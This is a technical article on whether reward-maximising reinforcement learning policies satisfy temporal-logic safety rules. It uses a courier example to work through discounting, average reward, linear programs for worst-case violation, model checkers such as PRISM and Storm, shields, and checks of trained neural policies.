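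The obstacle arises because the horizon is infinite, even though the immediate danger is small. With δ = 5 × 10⁻⁸, a courier who chooses the wrong street works for an average of 20 million steps before entering the yard. Over 1,000 steps, the wrong choice adds 0.005 percentage points to the risk of entering it.

### Which guarantees cover near-optimal policies

Researchers have found several ways round these theorems, each of which adds an assumption, weakens the guarantee or changes the rule.

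| Approach | Assumption or cost | Near-optimal policies covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward with γ close to 1 | γ must exceed an unknown threshold | No, only optimal ones |
| Average reward | No bound on the learning time | Yes |
| Discounted logic | Late violations count for less | Yes, for the changed rule |
| A deadline | Nothing after the deadline counts | Yes, up to the deadline |

A deadline is the simplest option. If the agent loses 1 at its first violation within H steps, receives no other reward and doesn't discount, its expected loss equals its probability of violating the rule by step H. A policy within 0.01 of optimal therefore has a violation probability within one percentage point of the lowest possible. However, the state has to include the number of steps left, which can multiply the number of states by H.

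Extra knowledge of the environment also helps. If the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, a learner that tries an action about 4,600 times in a given state has less than a 1% chance of missing any particular possible transition. Alur and colleagues cite PAC learners that use such a minimum probability, and another that needs to know only which transitions are possible, not how likely they are.

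With a complete model, the rule need not be translated into reward. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020), in *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, keep the LTL rule as a separate requirement. Their method uses a mixed integer linear program (an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers) to find a policy with the highest discounted reward among those that satisfy the rule with probability 1.

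### Discount factors close to 1

Bozkurt and colleagues use two discount factors. An accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ_B and discounts later rewards by γ_B. All other states give no reward and discount by γ, which has to approach 1 much faster than γ_B does.

A courier who visits the depot every ten steps satisfies GF depot with certainty, but with γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99 the value is only 0.10. Raising γ to 0.9999 gives about 0.92, and raising it to 0.999999 gives 0.999, because the steps between visits then barely reduce the value.

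For an invariant, every step before a violation is accepting and no reward follows it, so γ_B is the only discount factor that affects the value. The value is one minus the discounted violation, computed with γ_B.

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that, as γ approaches 1, the value of any policy approaches its satisfaction probability. When γ is above some threshold below 1, an optimal policy for the reward is therefore also optimal for the rule. This threshold, like the Blackwell threshold, depends on the transition probabilities. In the example with two districts, it is about 1 − 9δ, so a δ of one in a million requires a horizon of about 111,000 steps.

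The result doesn't extend to near-optimal policies, because the convergence is not equally fast for all of them. At any discount factor below 1, the delayed courier can have a value close to 1 and a satisfaction probability of zero.

A designer who uses this method also has to choose the discount factors without knowing the threshold. Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, give an explicit choice based on three quantities:

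- C is the expected number of visits to accepting states before a run becomes certain to fail.
- D is the expected number of non-accepting states the agent visits before a successful run settles into its final pattern.
- N is the expected number of steps between accepting states after that.

They set the largest reward to U = 1/C and the discount factor in non-accepting states to γ = 1 − 1/(CN + D). In an accepting state, the discount factor is one minus the reward. For a small grid with a gate that sends the agent in a random direction, C and D are at most about 10 and N is 1, which gives U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95. On this grid, learning failed to reach the optimal policy when they raised U to 0.5 or lowered γ to 0.9. Starting from U = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, lowering U to 0.01 or raising γ to 0.995 did not harm learning.

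If the designer knows only the number of states and the smallest positive transition probability, Shao and Kwiatkowska suggest bounding N by the number of states, and C and D by the number of states divided by that probability. With 100 states and a smallest probability of 0.01, γ then corresponds to a horizon of about a million steps.

Their theorem guarantees that suitable values of U and γ exist, but the explicit choice of U isn't always small enough. Suppose the courier can either work on a street that leads into the yard with probability 0.001 per step, or take a detour that enters the yard immediately with probability 60% and is otherwise safe forever. The street gives 1,000 accepting steps on average, so C = 1,000 and U = 0.001. With this reward, the street is worth about 0.5 and the detour 0.4. The reward-maximising courier therefore works on the street, where it is certain to break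 the rule eventually.

The suggested bound on C gives a smaller U that works here, but it would also fail if the detour were safe only 10% of the time. To be sure of the right choice, the designer also needs to know the gap between the satisfaction probabilities of the best and next-best policies.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) repeats the theorem and the choice of γ, and states explicitly that the environment must have finitely many states and actions. The thesis leaves open how to remove all other assumptions about the environment. Its guarantee also covers only optimal policies.

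### Average reward

Average reward avoids the problem of late violations. Suppose the courier receives 1 at every step until it breaks the rule and 0 from then on. A run that never breaks the rule averages 1 in the long run, and any other run averages 0, however late the violation comes. A policy's expected average reward therefore equals the probability that it obeys the rule, as Alur and colleagues show for safety and reachability rules.

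This translation is robust with ε′ = ε. The courier who waits for 677 deliveries before entering the yard has an average reward of zero, and so does the courier who takes a small risk at every step.

More complex rules are harder to translate. For GF depot, one might give a reward of 1 for each visit to the depot. A courier who always returns every 100 steps then averages 0.01 per step, while one who has an even chance of staying at the depot forever or never reaching it has an expected average of 0.5. The second courier scores higher despite breaking the rule with probability one half. Alur and colleagues prove that no single reward machine that reads only the labels works for this rule in every environment.

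*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) solves the problem with a reward machine that also reads the states and records every transition seen so far. It works for all ω-regular rules, which include every LTL formula. The machine searches for a set of states where the agent could stay forever and satisfy the rule by using one fixed action in each state. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent follows those actions. If the agent takes a different action, rewards stop until it discovers a new transition, since that transition may show that the machine's map was incomplete.

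A policy's average reward under this machine never exceeds its satisfaction probability, and the highest achievable values of the two are equal. A policy within ε of the best average reward is therefore also within ε of the best satisfaction probability. The drawback is the machine's size, since 20 possible transitions already give about a million sets of transitions that it might have to store.

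The translation doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because average reward is also sensitive to tiny changes in the transition probabilities, and so no learner has a PAC guarantee for average reward either. The 2024 paper proves a weaker result, learning in the limit, which answers a question Alur and colleagues had left open.

Its algorithm solves a sequence of discounted problems. In round k, it calls a PAC learner with discount factor 1 − 1/k, accuracy 1/k and failure probability 1/k². The failure probabilities add up to about 1.6 over all rounds, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. A policy whose average reward is below the best by g loses roughly gk in discounted value, which eventually exceeds the allowed error of 1/k. There are only finitely many deterministic, memoryless policies, so if the learner returns only policies of this kind, every successful round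 from some point on returns one with the best average reward.

The learner must return deterministic policies, because a courier who takes a small enough risk at every step can meet the accuracy target in any round.

The algorithm also gives no signal when it has reached the right policy. In the example with two districts and δ = 10⁻⁶, the best discounted policy becomes the right one only after about round 111,000. By the general bound of Chen and colleagues, a learner needs on the order of k⁵ samples for each state and action in round k, which is about 10²⁵ at that point. A learner designed for this one problem would need far fewer, but no fixed number is guaranteed to be enough for a general learner.

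### Discounting the rule itself

The remaining option is to change the rule so that late violations count for less. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) studies a version of LTL in which each time operator has a discount factor λ below 1. Each run gets a score between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or fail. "Always p" is worth 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at step n, and "eventually p" is worth λⁿ if p first holds at step n.

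For the courier's invariant, a policy's value is again one minus its discounted violation. Bozkurt and colleagues use this value to approximate the original rule, whereas here it is the objective. An ε-optimal policy therefore has a discounted violation at most ε above the lowest possible, and this guarantee does not depend on an unknown threshold.

A PAC learner exists for this logic because events far in the future barely affect the value. At λ = 0.99, everything after 459 steps can change a run's value by at most 0.01. The learner can therefore solve a 459-step version of the problem, with the history of labels recorded in the state, and obtain a policy within 0.02 of optimal. In the example with two streets and δ = 5 × 10⁻⁸, choosing the wrong street lowers the value by about 0.000005, so the learner can meet that bound without finding out which street is safe.

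If all operators share the same discount factor λ, a finite reward machine gives exactly the value of the formula. If their discount factors differ, an optimal policy may need unlimited memory, but finite memory is enough to come within any chosen ε of the optimal value.

Discounting can also change what a combination of rules requires. In ordinary LTL, no run can satisfy "always stay out of the yard and eventually enter it". In the discounted version, the value of "and" is the smaller of the two parts' values, so at λ = 0.99 the best courier stays out for 69 steps and then goes in, for a value of almost 0.5. A designer who combines an invariant with a conflicting task may therefore get an optimal policy that breaks the invariant at a set time.

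## Can every near-optimal policy be checked at once?

Whether a reward comes from a formula or from a designer's own numbers, the standard check examines a single policy. The bound ε/Δ covers every near-optimal policy, but it treats each unsafe action as if it lost only as much reward as the unsafe action that loses the least in the model. A designer who has the model can instead compute the exact maximum violation among all policies whose value from the start is at least V* − ε. If that maximum is acceptable, it doesn't matter which of these policies the learner returns. Gunter and colleagues define a safe environment using the same kind of query, with time to shutdown in place of violations.

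How useful the answer is depends on whether late violations count for less.

### A linear program for the worst case

For the discounted violation, one linear program gives the answer. Its variables are the discounted frequencies x(s, a), where x(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with a visit at time t counting as γ^t. Let c(s, a) be the probability that action a in state s breaks the rule for the first time. The state of the product MDP already records whether the agent has broken it before. The program is:

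maximise Σ c(s, a) x(s, a)

subject to

- Σ x(s′, a) over actions a = start(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a) over all s and a, for every state s′
- Σ r(s, a) x(s, a) ≥ V* − ε
- x(s, a) ≥ 0.

Here start(s′) is the probability that the run begins in s′, and V* is the best value achievable from the start. The first constraint requires the agent to act in each state as often as it starts or arrives there. The second allows only policies whose value is at most ε below V*.

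Every policy's frequencies satisfy these constraints, even if the policy randomises or uses memory. Conversely, any solution gives a memoryless policy, which takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the total frequency of s. Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger reduced problems with several discounted rewards to linear programming in this way in 2006, according to Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*. The program has one variable for each state-action pair and one more constraint than there are states, so a solver needs only polynomial time.

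When the courier is on duty, let d be the frequency of deliveries and y the frequency of cutting through the yard. The first constraint is d + y = 1 + 0.99d, so d = 100(1 − y). The value is then d + 10y = 100 − 90y, which is at least 100 − ε when y ≤ ε/90. With only one kind of unsafe action, the exact answer equals the bound.

### The shape of the curve

The two differ once some violations lose more reward than others. Suppose that on one day in ten the yard gives a reward of 90 instead of 10, and the courier knows which kind of day it is before the first step. Cutting through immediately loses 10 on those days and 90 on the others, so Δ is 10.

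| Loss ε (out of 100) | Highest discounted violation | Bound ε/Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 20% | 100% |
| 40 | 53% | no limit |
| 82 | 100% | no limit |

To break the rule as often as possible, the courier starts with the violations that lose the least reward. Those run out at ε = 1, and each remaining violation loses nine times as much.

As ε grows, the worst-case violation never falls, and its graph always consists of straight pieces, each less steep than the one before. The graph can't become steeper because an agent can choose between policies at random. If one policy loses 2 and another loses 4, an agent that tosses a coin to pick one before it starts loses 3 on average, and its violation is the average of theirs. The worst case at 3 is therefore at least halfway between the worst cases at 2 and 4.

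At ε = 0, the curve starts at the value for the worst optimal policy. In the example, this value is zero because every optimal courier delivers forever. If cutting through the yard earned a reward of 100 on the special days, it would tie with delivering, and the curve would start at 10%.

The slope is the amount of violation that one more unit of lost reward allows. Its reciprocal is the bonus for breaking the rule that would be just enough to make an optimal courier indifferent about the violations on that piece. On the first piece, the slope is 1/10, so a bonus of 10 would make the courier indifferent about cutting through on the special days. On the second piece, the bonus is 90. If the first slope is steep, a small mistake in the reward for the forbidden event could make the best policy unsafe. If all optimal policies are safe and p₀ is the smallest sufficient penalty, the bonus for the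 first piece is also the p − p₀ in the bound for penalties.

### A jump just above zero

We cannot use the linear program to answer the same question about the violation probability, because policies with identical discounted frequencies can have different violation probabilities. In the original example, two couriers can each lose 1 in different ways. One makes a single random choice at the start, cutting through at once with probability 1/90 and otherwise delivering forever. The other takes a fixed risk of about 0.00011 at every step. Both have the same discounted frequencies, with y = 1/90, but the first has a violation probability of 1.1% and the second is certain to enter the yard eventually.

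So for the original courier, the highest violation probability is 0 at ε = 0 and 1 at every ε above zero, because either a constant small risk or a long enough delay fits within any positive tolerance. The coin-toss argument still applies, and it implies that this curve can jump only at zero.

*Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025) helps to locate the cause by proving that, for policies with several objectives, the set of achievable combinations of expected payoffs is closed if the payoffs are continuous. If the payoffs are also bounded, this rules out a jump. A payoff is continuous if events far enough in the future barely change it. Discounted reward and discounted violation are continuous, but whether a run ever enters the yard is not, because two runs can be identical for a million steps before only one of them enters. Couriers can get arbitrarily close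 to a value of 100 with a violation probability of 1, but no courier achieves that combination.

The jump also requires that an agent behaving optimally can still break the rule much later. Suppose that after each delivery the job ends safely with probability 1%. Delivering is then worth about 50.3, and cutting through loses 40.3. A courier who plans to cut through after k deliveries gets that far with probability 0.99^k, and the loss at the start is 40.3 × 0.99^(2k), because discounting shrinks it by the same factor again. The highest violation probability is therefore about

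√(ε/40.3).

The curve has no jump, but it is vertical at zero. A loss of 1% of the best value allows a violation probability of 11%, and reducing that probability to 1% requires an ε of 0.004.

### Questions with a useful answer

A designer who cares about undiscounted violations can change the question in a few ways.

With a deadline, the query is for the probability of a violation by step T. The linear program needs a separate copy of each state for every step up to T, so 1,000 states and 500 steps give half a million copies. For the courier, the result equals the earlier deadline bound, for example 3.0% by step 100 at ε = 1. In models where some violations reduce the return more than others, the result can be much lower than that bound.

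The designer can also consider only deterministic policies that are ε-optimal in every state. For the courier, the worst case is then 0 when ε is below 90 and 1 when ε is 90 or more. A linear program can't enforce this restriction because its solutions may randomise and its reward constraint applies only at the start. However, a simple check on individual actions gives a safe approximation.

The reward can also be undiscounted, so that delaying a violation no longer reduces the penalty. Suppose the courier has 100 parcels, gets 1 for each, and loses 5 on entering the yard at any time. An ε-optimal courier then enters with probability at most ε/5. This works only if total reward is finite. If deliveries could go on forever, a courier with a one-in-a-million chance of delivering forever would have infinite expected reward, and entering the yard in all other cases would not lower it. *Quantitative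 Multi-Objective Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, gives a small example of this effect, warns that it could mask errors in a design, and excludes such models.

Average reward avoids that problem too. *Multi-objective Optimization of Long-run Average and Total Rewards* (2021) presents an efficient procedure for queries that mix average and total rewards.

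### Multi-objective model checking

Existing tools for multi-objective model checking can compute these trade-offs. Etessami and colleagues ask whether a single policy can satisfy several temporal-logic formulas, each with at least a given probability. They reduce this to reaching several sets of target states and solve it with a linear program much like the one above. Without discounting, the expected number of visits to a state can be infinite, so they first remove states from which the agent can't reach any target.

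Their running time grows polynomially with the model but doubly exponentially with the length of the formulas, which is no worse than for a single formula. A designer who has already chosen ε doesn't need the whole trade-off curve. The curve can be harder to write down, because the number of its corners can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of states, but they show how to approximate it in polynomial time.

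Forejt and colleagues added expected total rewards and a "numerical query", which finds the best value of one objective among the policies that satisfy limits on the others. The worst case can be found with such a query, by maximising the violation among policies with a reward of at least V* − ε.

Linear programs become slow on large models. In a later paper, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, replaced them with a series of ordinary MDPs, each of which maximises a weighted sum of the objectives. For the worst-case query, a weighted sum amounts to paying the agent a bonus for breaking the rule. With the two kinds of day, the method would run like this:

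1. Maximising reward alone gives a loss of 0 and a violation of 0. Maximising violation alone gives a loss of 82 and a violation of 1.
2. The line between these points corresponds to a bonus of 82. With that bonus, the best courier cuts through only on the special days, which gives a new corner with a loss of 1 and a violation of 10%.
3. The lines from the new corner to the other two points correspond to bonuses of 10 and 90. Neither produces anything beyond its line, so the curve is complete.

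In the worst case the number of such steps is exponential, but none of the numerical queries in the 2012 experiments took more than eight. On a model of a consensus protocol with 61,017 states, the linear program took 144 seconds and the new method took 0.87. On a version with 181,129 states, the linear program ran out of memory and the new method took 2.8 seconds. A scheduling model with about 2.5 million states took over an hour.

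The model checker PRISM includes both methods. The manual page PRISM's *Multi-objective Properties* lists probabilities of temporal-logic formulas, expected total rewards and versions of these with a deadline, but no discounted objective. A designer can get round this with the random stopping time used earlier. If the run ends with probability 1 − γ after each step, the undiscounted quantities equal the discounted ones. For the courier at ε = 1, the query would be

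`multi(Pmax=? [ F "yard" ], R{"pay"}>=99 [ C ])`

and the correct answer is 1/90. The 2012 method requires rewards that are not negative, so a design with penalties needs a constant added to every reward, including those after the job has ended. This raises the value of every policy by the same amount.

Storm's *Properties* page documents the same kinds of query. Storm can also export the policy behind a multi-objective result, according to the announcement of version 1.11.0 (Storm, 2025), so a designer can see what the worst policy does. The same release added discounted properties for MDPs.

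The 2012 experiments stopped value iteration when a sweep changed the values by less than 10⁻⁶. This rule can give badly wrong probabilities, but the random ending greatly reduces that risk. At γ = 0.99, the changes shrink by at least 1% per sweep, so each computed value is off by at most about 0.0001.

### A quicker check on actions

For deterministic policies that are ε-optimal in every state, a designer can do without multi-objective tools. The check extends the earlier one for ties:

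1. Compute Q* on the product MDP.
2. In each state, keep only the actions with V*(s) − Q*(s, a) ≤ ε.
3. Search for a path from the start to a forbidden state that uses only these actions.

If there is no such path, every deterministic policy that is ε-optimal in every state keeps the invariant. The proof is the same as the earlier one for ε below Δ. If such a policy π takes action a in state s, then V*(s) − ε ≤ V^π(s) ≤ Q*(s, a), so Q*(s, a) is at most ε below V*(s) and step 2 kept a. This holds in every state that π visits, so each of its runs stays within the graph that step 3 searched. The same proof works for a policy with memory if it is ε-optimal after every history.

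The solver's values may be slightly wrong. If each computed Q* value is within δ of the true one, the computed loss of an action is off by at most 2δ. The check then stays valid if step 2 keeps every action with a computed loss of up to ε + 2δ.

The check passes whenever ε is below Δ, because no unsafe action then remains after step 2. It can also pass when Δ is zero. In the earlier example with a second district, the best action in that district is to cut through the yard, but moving there loses 40.6. For any ε below 40.6, step 2 removes the move, so the search never reaches that district.

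The check also covers randomised policies that never give positive probability to an action losing more than ε. It does not cover the courier who takes a small risk at every step. At ε = 1, step 2 removes the cut, which loses 90, but this courier still makes it occasionally and remains 1-optimal in every state.

### False alarms

Finding a path in step 3 doesn't prove that an unsafe near-optimal policy exists, because the check lets each action lose up to ε, while a near-optimal policy's combined losses must stay within ε.

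Suppose the courier comes to a junction. The main road gives a reward of 1 and leads to ordinary deliveries on streets without a yard, so it is worth 100. A detour gives 0.4 and leads to a second junction with the same choice, and a detour there leads to a third. The third detour goes through the yard, after which deliveries continue as usual. Each detour loses 0.6, so at ε = 1 the check keeps all of them and finds a path into the yard. But a courier who takes all three loses

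0.6 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99²) ≈ 1.78

at the first junction, which is more than ε allows. Every deterministic policy that is 1-optimal in every state stays out of the yard, and the alarm is false for any ε from 0.6 up to 1.78.

Small changes to the layout can make the alarm correct. Suppose the courier can stay at a junction and make ordinary deliveries there. A courier with memory can then take one detour, make 100 deliveries, take the next detour, make another 100 deliveries and take the last detour, which leads it into the yard. Because discounting shrinks the later losses, this courier is at most 0.90 short of the optimum after any history.

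After an alarm, the designer can test the path directly by fixing the actions along it, acting optimally everywhere else, and computing the resulting policy's value in every state. If the policy loses at most ε in every state, the designer has found a deterministic near-optimal policy that breaks the rule. If it loses more, other paths may still be dangerous. When every transition is certain and the agent can't return to a state it has left, a shortest-path search that uses each action's discounted loss as its length can determine whether a policy can break the rule while losing at most ε from the start state. In the example, the shortest route to the yard has length 1.78.

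### Permissive controllers

The actions left after step 2 form a permissive policy, which allows several actions in a state without choosing between them. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, use such policies to check neural networks. For example, they make a policy ignore one feature of the state by allowing every action it would choose for any value of that feature within a group. Because choices remain, the result is a smaller MDP instead of a Markov chain, and a model checker can compute the lowest and highest probability of an event over all ways of making them.

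The same calculation makes the action check more informative. If the search finds a path to the yard, the model checker can compute the highest probability of a violation using only the remaining actions. If the path depends on one unlikely slip, that probability may be only 0.01%, which some designers would accept.

Permissive controller synthesis works in the opposite direction, starting from the safety requirement and looking for a large set of actions such that every way of choosing among them meets the requirement. The designer can then let even a badly trained learner choose freely from that set.

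For a strict invariant, a graph search finds the single largest set, which contains every action that can't lead out of the safe states. When some risk is acceptable, there may be no single largest set. Suppose the courier passes two shortcuts on every job, each with a 0.6% risk of entering the yard, and the limit is 1%. The designer can allow either shortcut but not both, because taking both carries a risk of about 1.2%. Choosing between such sets is an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables, and Storm can solve it with mixed integer linear programming or with a solver for logical constraints.

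### Blocking unsafe actions at run time

A shield is a program that enforces such a set while the agent runs. Before each step, it checks the agent's proposed action and substitutes a safe one if that action could lead out of the safe states. Every policy then keeps the invariant, as in an MDP with the unsafe actions removed, so the designer doesn't have to choose an ε, and the reward and discount factor don't matter. For a strict invariant, the designer needs to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

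This is a much stronger guarantee than the action check can give, but it holds only while the shield works and can identify the agent's state. The action check needs nothing at run time, because it tests whether the reward already discourages violations. Both depend on a model that includes every possible transition, so if the model omits a way into the yard, the shield will not stop the courier from taking it.

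A shield can also hide a badly designed reward. At γ = 0.89, the best courier tries to cut through the yard at every step, so the shield has to stop it every time. If the shield misses one attempt in a million, this courier has about a 0.1% chance of entering the yard within 1,000 steps. With the same shield, a courier at γ = 0.99 that proposes the cut with probability 0.0001 per step has about a one in ten million chance of entering over the same period. By running the action check before relying on a shield, the designer can find out whether the reward favors actions the shield will have to block.

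If the designer tolerates some risk, a shield that judges each action separately has a problem much like the one behind the false alarms, except that here it allows too much risk. A shield that allows any action with a risk of at most 1% will let the courier take 100 actions that each carry a 1% risk, and the probability of a violation over those 100 actions is 63%.

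## What do trained policies do when they are checked?

Whether a designer needs a shield depends on how often trained policies take unsafe actions. The best-known example of trained policies doing so is the cliff-walking experiment in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. An agent crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, and the ten squares between those corners are a cliff. Each move gives a reward of −1, but stepping into the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Rewards are not discounted, and the agent always moves in the direction it chooses.

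The shortest route runs along the cliff edge and has a return of −13. Q-learning finds this route, but during training the agent takes a random action 10% of the time. One of the four moves leads off the cliff, so the agent has a 2.5% chance of falling at each step along the edge, or about 22% over the ten squares. The return per episode settles at roughly −50.

Sutton and Barto compare this with Sarsa, which updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next, even if that action is random. Q-learning uses the best available action instead. Sarsa therefore learns the value of the exploring policy, including the effect of its falls. It takes a longer path through the upper part of the grid, and its return settles at roughly −25.

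The order reverses when exploration is switched off. The Q-learning agent earns −13 and never falls, while a route along the top row earns −17. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) notes that researchers often train Q-learning agents with exploration and evaluate them without it. Sarsa also reaches the optimal values if exploration declines to zero during training, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

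The falls don't come from a near tie in value, because stepping off the cliff loses at least 100, almost eight times as much as the whole optimal route. A single fall brings the return down to −113 or lower, so an agent that earned −50 without any randomness could not have fallen.

### Following a network through a model

A policy on a small grid can be stored in a table, but most trained policies are neural networks. In *COOL-MC*, Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) presented a tool that connects such networks to the model checker Storm.

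1. Start in the initial state and compute the network's action there.
2. Add every state that this action can lead to, with its probability.
3. Repeat for each new state until no more appear.
4. Pass the resulting Markov chain to Storm, which computes the violation probability.

The tool uses only the network's output, so the number of layers doesn't matter. The amount of computation depends on how many states the policy can reach. The tool requires a memoryless policy and a model with discrete states and actions.

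Many training methods, including proximal policy optimisation (PPO), train a network to give each action a probability. The original tool followed only the most likely action. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) extended it to follow every action with a positive probability and to weight each action's transitions by that probability. For example, if the network moves up with probability 0.3 and that move reaches a certain state with probability 0.2, the tool adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the chain's probability of going to that state.

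### Reward and verified risk for the same policy

Gross and Spieker trained one PPO policy on each of three simplified games and checked each policy both ways. The reward in the table is an average over 100 training episodes.

| Game | Reward | Event checked | Most likely action | Sampled actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.78 | Crossing the road safely | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Avoidance | 6,194 | Collision within 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 |
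| Crazy Climber | 76.22 | Collision at any time | 0.0 | 1.0 |

In Crazy Climber, the agent climbs a wall while objects fall towards it, and each level gives a reward of 1. The agent never collides if it always takes the network's most likely action, but if it samples from the network's probabilities, it eventually collides with probability 1.0. That figure doesn't show how soon the collision will happen, as with the courier who takes a small risk at every step.

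In the other two games, the reward itself measures safety. Avoidance gives a reward of 100 for each step without a collision, so the average episode had about 62 safe steps. This is close to the average of about 55 steps before a collision that we would expect from a constant risk per step with an 84% chance of collision within 100 steps. Freeway gives a reward of 1 for crossing, and the episode ends when the chicken gets across or a car hits it, so the expected reward is the probability of crossing. The training average overstated this probability by about eight percentage points, which could be chance in a sample of 100 episodes.

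Gross and Spieker don't compare these rewards with the best achievable ones, so we can't tell how far from optimal the policies were. The 84% in Avoidance could come from poor training or from collisions that no policy can prevent.

A more recent example does include a comparison. Gross (2026), in another paper titled *COOL-MC*, trained a PPO policy to maintain three bridges for 20 years on a limited budget. Each year, the agent chooses no work, minor work, major work or replacement for each bridge. It earns 1 minus the cost of the work, which is 1/12 for minor work on one bridge, unless the run ends that year. A run ends when a bridge fails or after 20 years.

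The trained policy has a 3.55% probability of letting a bridge fail and an 11.9% probability of letting one reach critical condition, although the lowest achievable probability is 0% for both. Gross warns that the deterioration rates are artificial, so we can learn little about real bridges from these percentages.

A designer who looks only at the return could easily miss this risk. A run earns at most about 19, so even if 3.55% of runs earned nothing, the average would fall by less than 0.7.

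Gross attributes the difference from 0% to suboptimal learning, but the reward may be partly responsible. The final year gives no reward whether or not a bridge fails, so repairing a bridge and neglecting it are equally good in that year and the safety gap is zero. A year earlier, skipping a minor repair increases the expected return if the repair would have removed a failure risk of less than about 8%. The 0% is the lowest failure probability any policy can achieve, but the policy with the highest return may have a higher one. The standard check would distinguish the two causes.

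*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) compares a neural network with a lookup table for avoiding aircraft collisions, and reports slightly higher probabilities of a near collision for the network. The network's figures are upper bounds, though, so the method of calculation may explain some of the difference.

### Estimating violations by sampling

When a model has too many states to enumerate, a designer can simulate runs and count the violations. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a version called deep statistical model checking, which Gros and colleagues proposed in 2022. The network chooses the actions, an executable model supplies the outcomes, and the share of runs that break the rule is used to estimate the probability of a violation. Gros and colleagues tested the method on Racetrack,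 a task in which a car has to reach a goal quickly without hitting a wall.

The number of runs a tester needs doesn't depend on the size of the model. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, about 18,400 independent runs are enough to estimate any violation probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Showing that violations are very rare takes many more runs. If a tester sees no violation in n runs, the 95% upper limit on the probability is about 3/n, so showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a violation. Each run also has to end, and a policy that breaks the rule only after that will pass.

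Sampling is still more informative than measuring how often a network agrees with an expert. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) illustrates this with Frozen Lake, a grid of slippery ice with holes in it. A network may choose the expert's action in every state but one, and there choose an action that leads into a hole. The paper recommends simulating both policies and comparing their average rewards. For safety, a tester should count the falls separately, because a fall in a rarely visited state barely changes the average. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (2020) also finds total reward too uninformative, and adds measures of how often a network satisfies or violates a safety property.

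### A hundred copies of one optimal policy

Gross, Betten and Spieker studied how much training runs on the same data differ. In their model, a taxi has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They used Storm to compute a policy that succeeds with certainty, recorded its action in every state, and trained 100 networks to copy those actions, changing only the random seed.

COOL-MC built the Markov chain for each network. For 82 networks, the chains were identical and the taxi always completed its five jobs. The other 18 fell into nine groups with different behaviour. None of them was guaranteed to complete the jobs, and some never did.

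The researchers then took five of the successful networks, which behaved identically but weighted features such as fuel and position differently. They raised the number of jobs without retraining the networks.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 or 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Network 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 0% |
| Network 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
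| Network 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Network 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Best choice among the five | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The exact check at five jobs did not reveal these differences. It covered every state the taxi could reach in the original task, but the longer tasks led to states outside that set.

Voting helped with six and seven jobs. With eight, it failed every time, while a network picked at random from the five would have succeeded 4.6% of the time. The last row shows a permissive policy, which allows any action chosen by at least one network. Its 100% means that some way of choosing among those actions always works, but a planner still has to find it. The search is easier than in the full model because there are 6,209 states instead of 72,064.

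This study deliberately selects policies with identical behaviour, so it does not measure how much near-optimal policies differ in safety. The 18 failures are more relevant, since they show that small differences in training can turn a policy that always succeeds into one that doesn't. But the networks learned by copying actions, without any reward, so there is no ε to compare their failures with.

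### Why the most likely action can be safe when the sampled one isn't

Some training methods encourage exploration by rewarding randomness. In each state, they add a bonus of α times the policy's entropy, where α is called the temperature and entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. *Viability of Future Actions*, by Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, examines the effect of combining this bonus with a penalty for failure.

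The optimal policy for this combined objective chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(q/α), where q is the action's value including future bonuses and penalties. An exponential is never zero, so every action has some chance of being chosen, including the unsafe ones. A larger penalty makes unsafe actions rarer by lowering their value, but no finite penalty eliminates them.

Suppose an unsafe action's q is 10 below the best action's, and α is 1. The policy then takes the unsafe action about e⁻¹⁰ = 0.000045 times as often as the best one. If the agent faces this choice at every step, it has about a 4% chance of taking the unsafe action within 1,000 steps and 36% within 10,000. Widening the difference to 20 cuts the chance over 10,000 steps to about 0.002%, but if α also doubles, the chance returns to 36%.

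As before, always taking the most likely action avoids this problem. That action has the highest q, so it is safe once the penalty lowers the q of every unsafe action below that of the best safe one. Massiani and colleagues prove that a finite penalty is enough in deterministic environments with finitely many states and actions.

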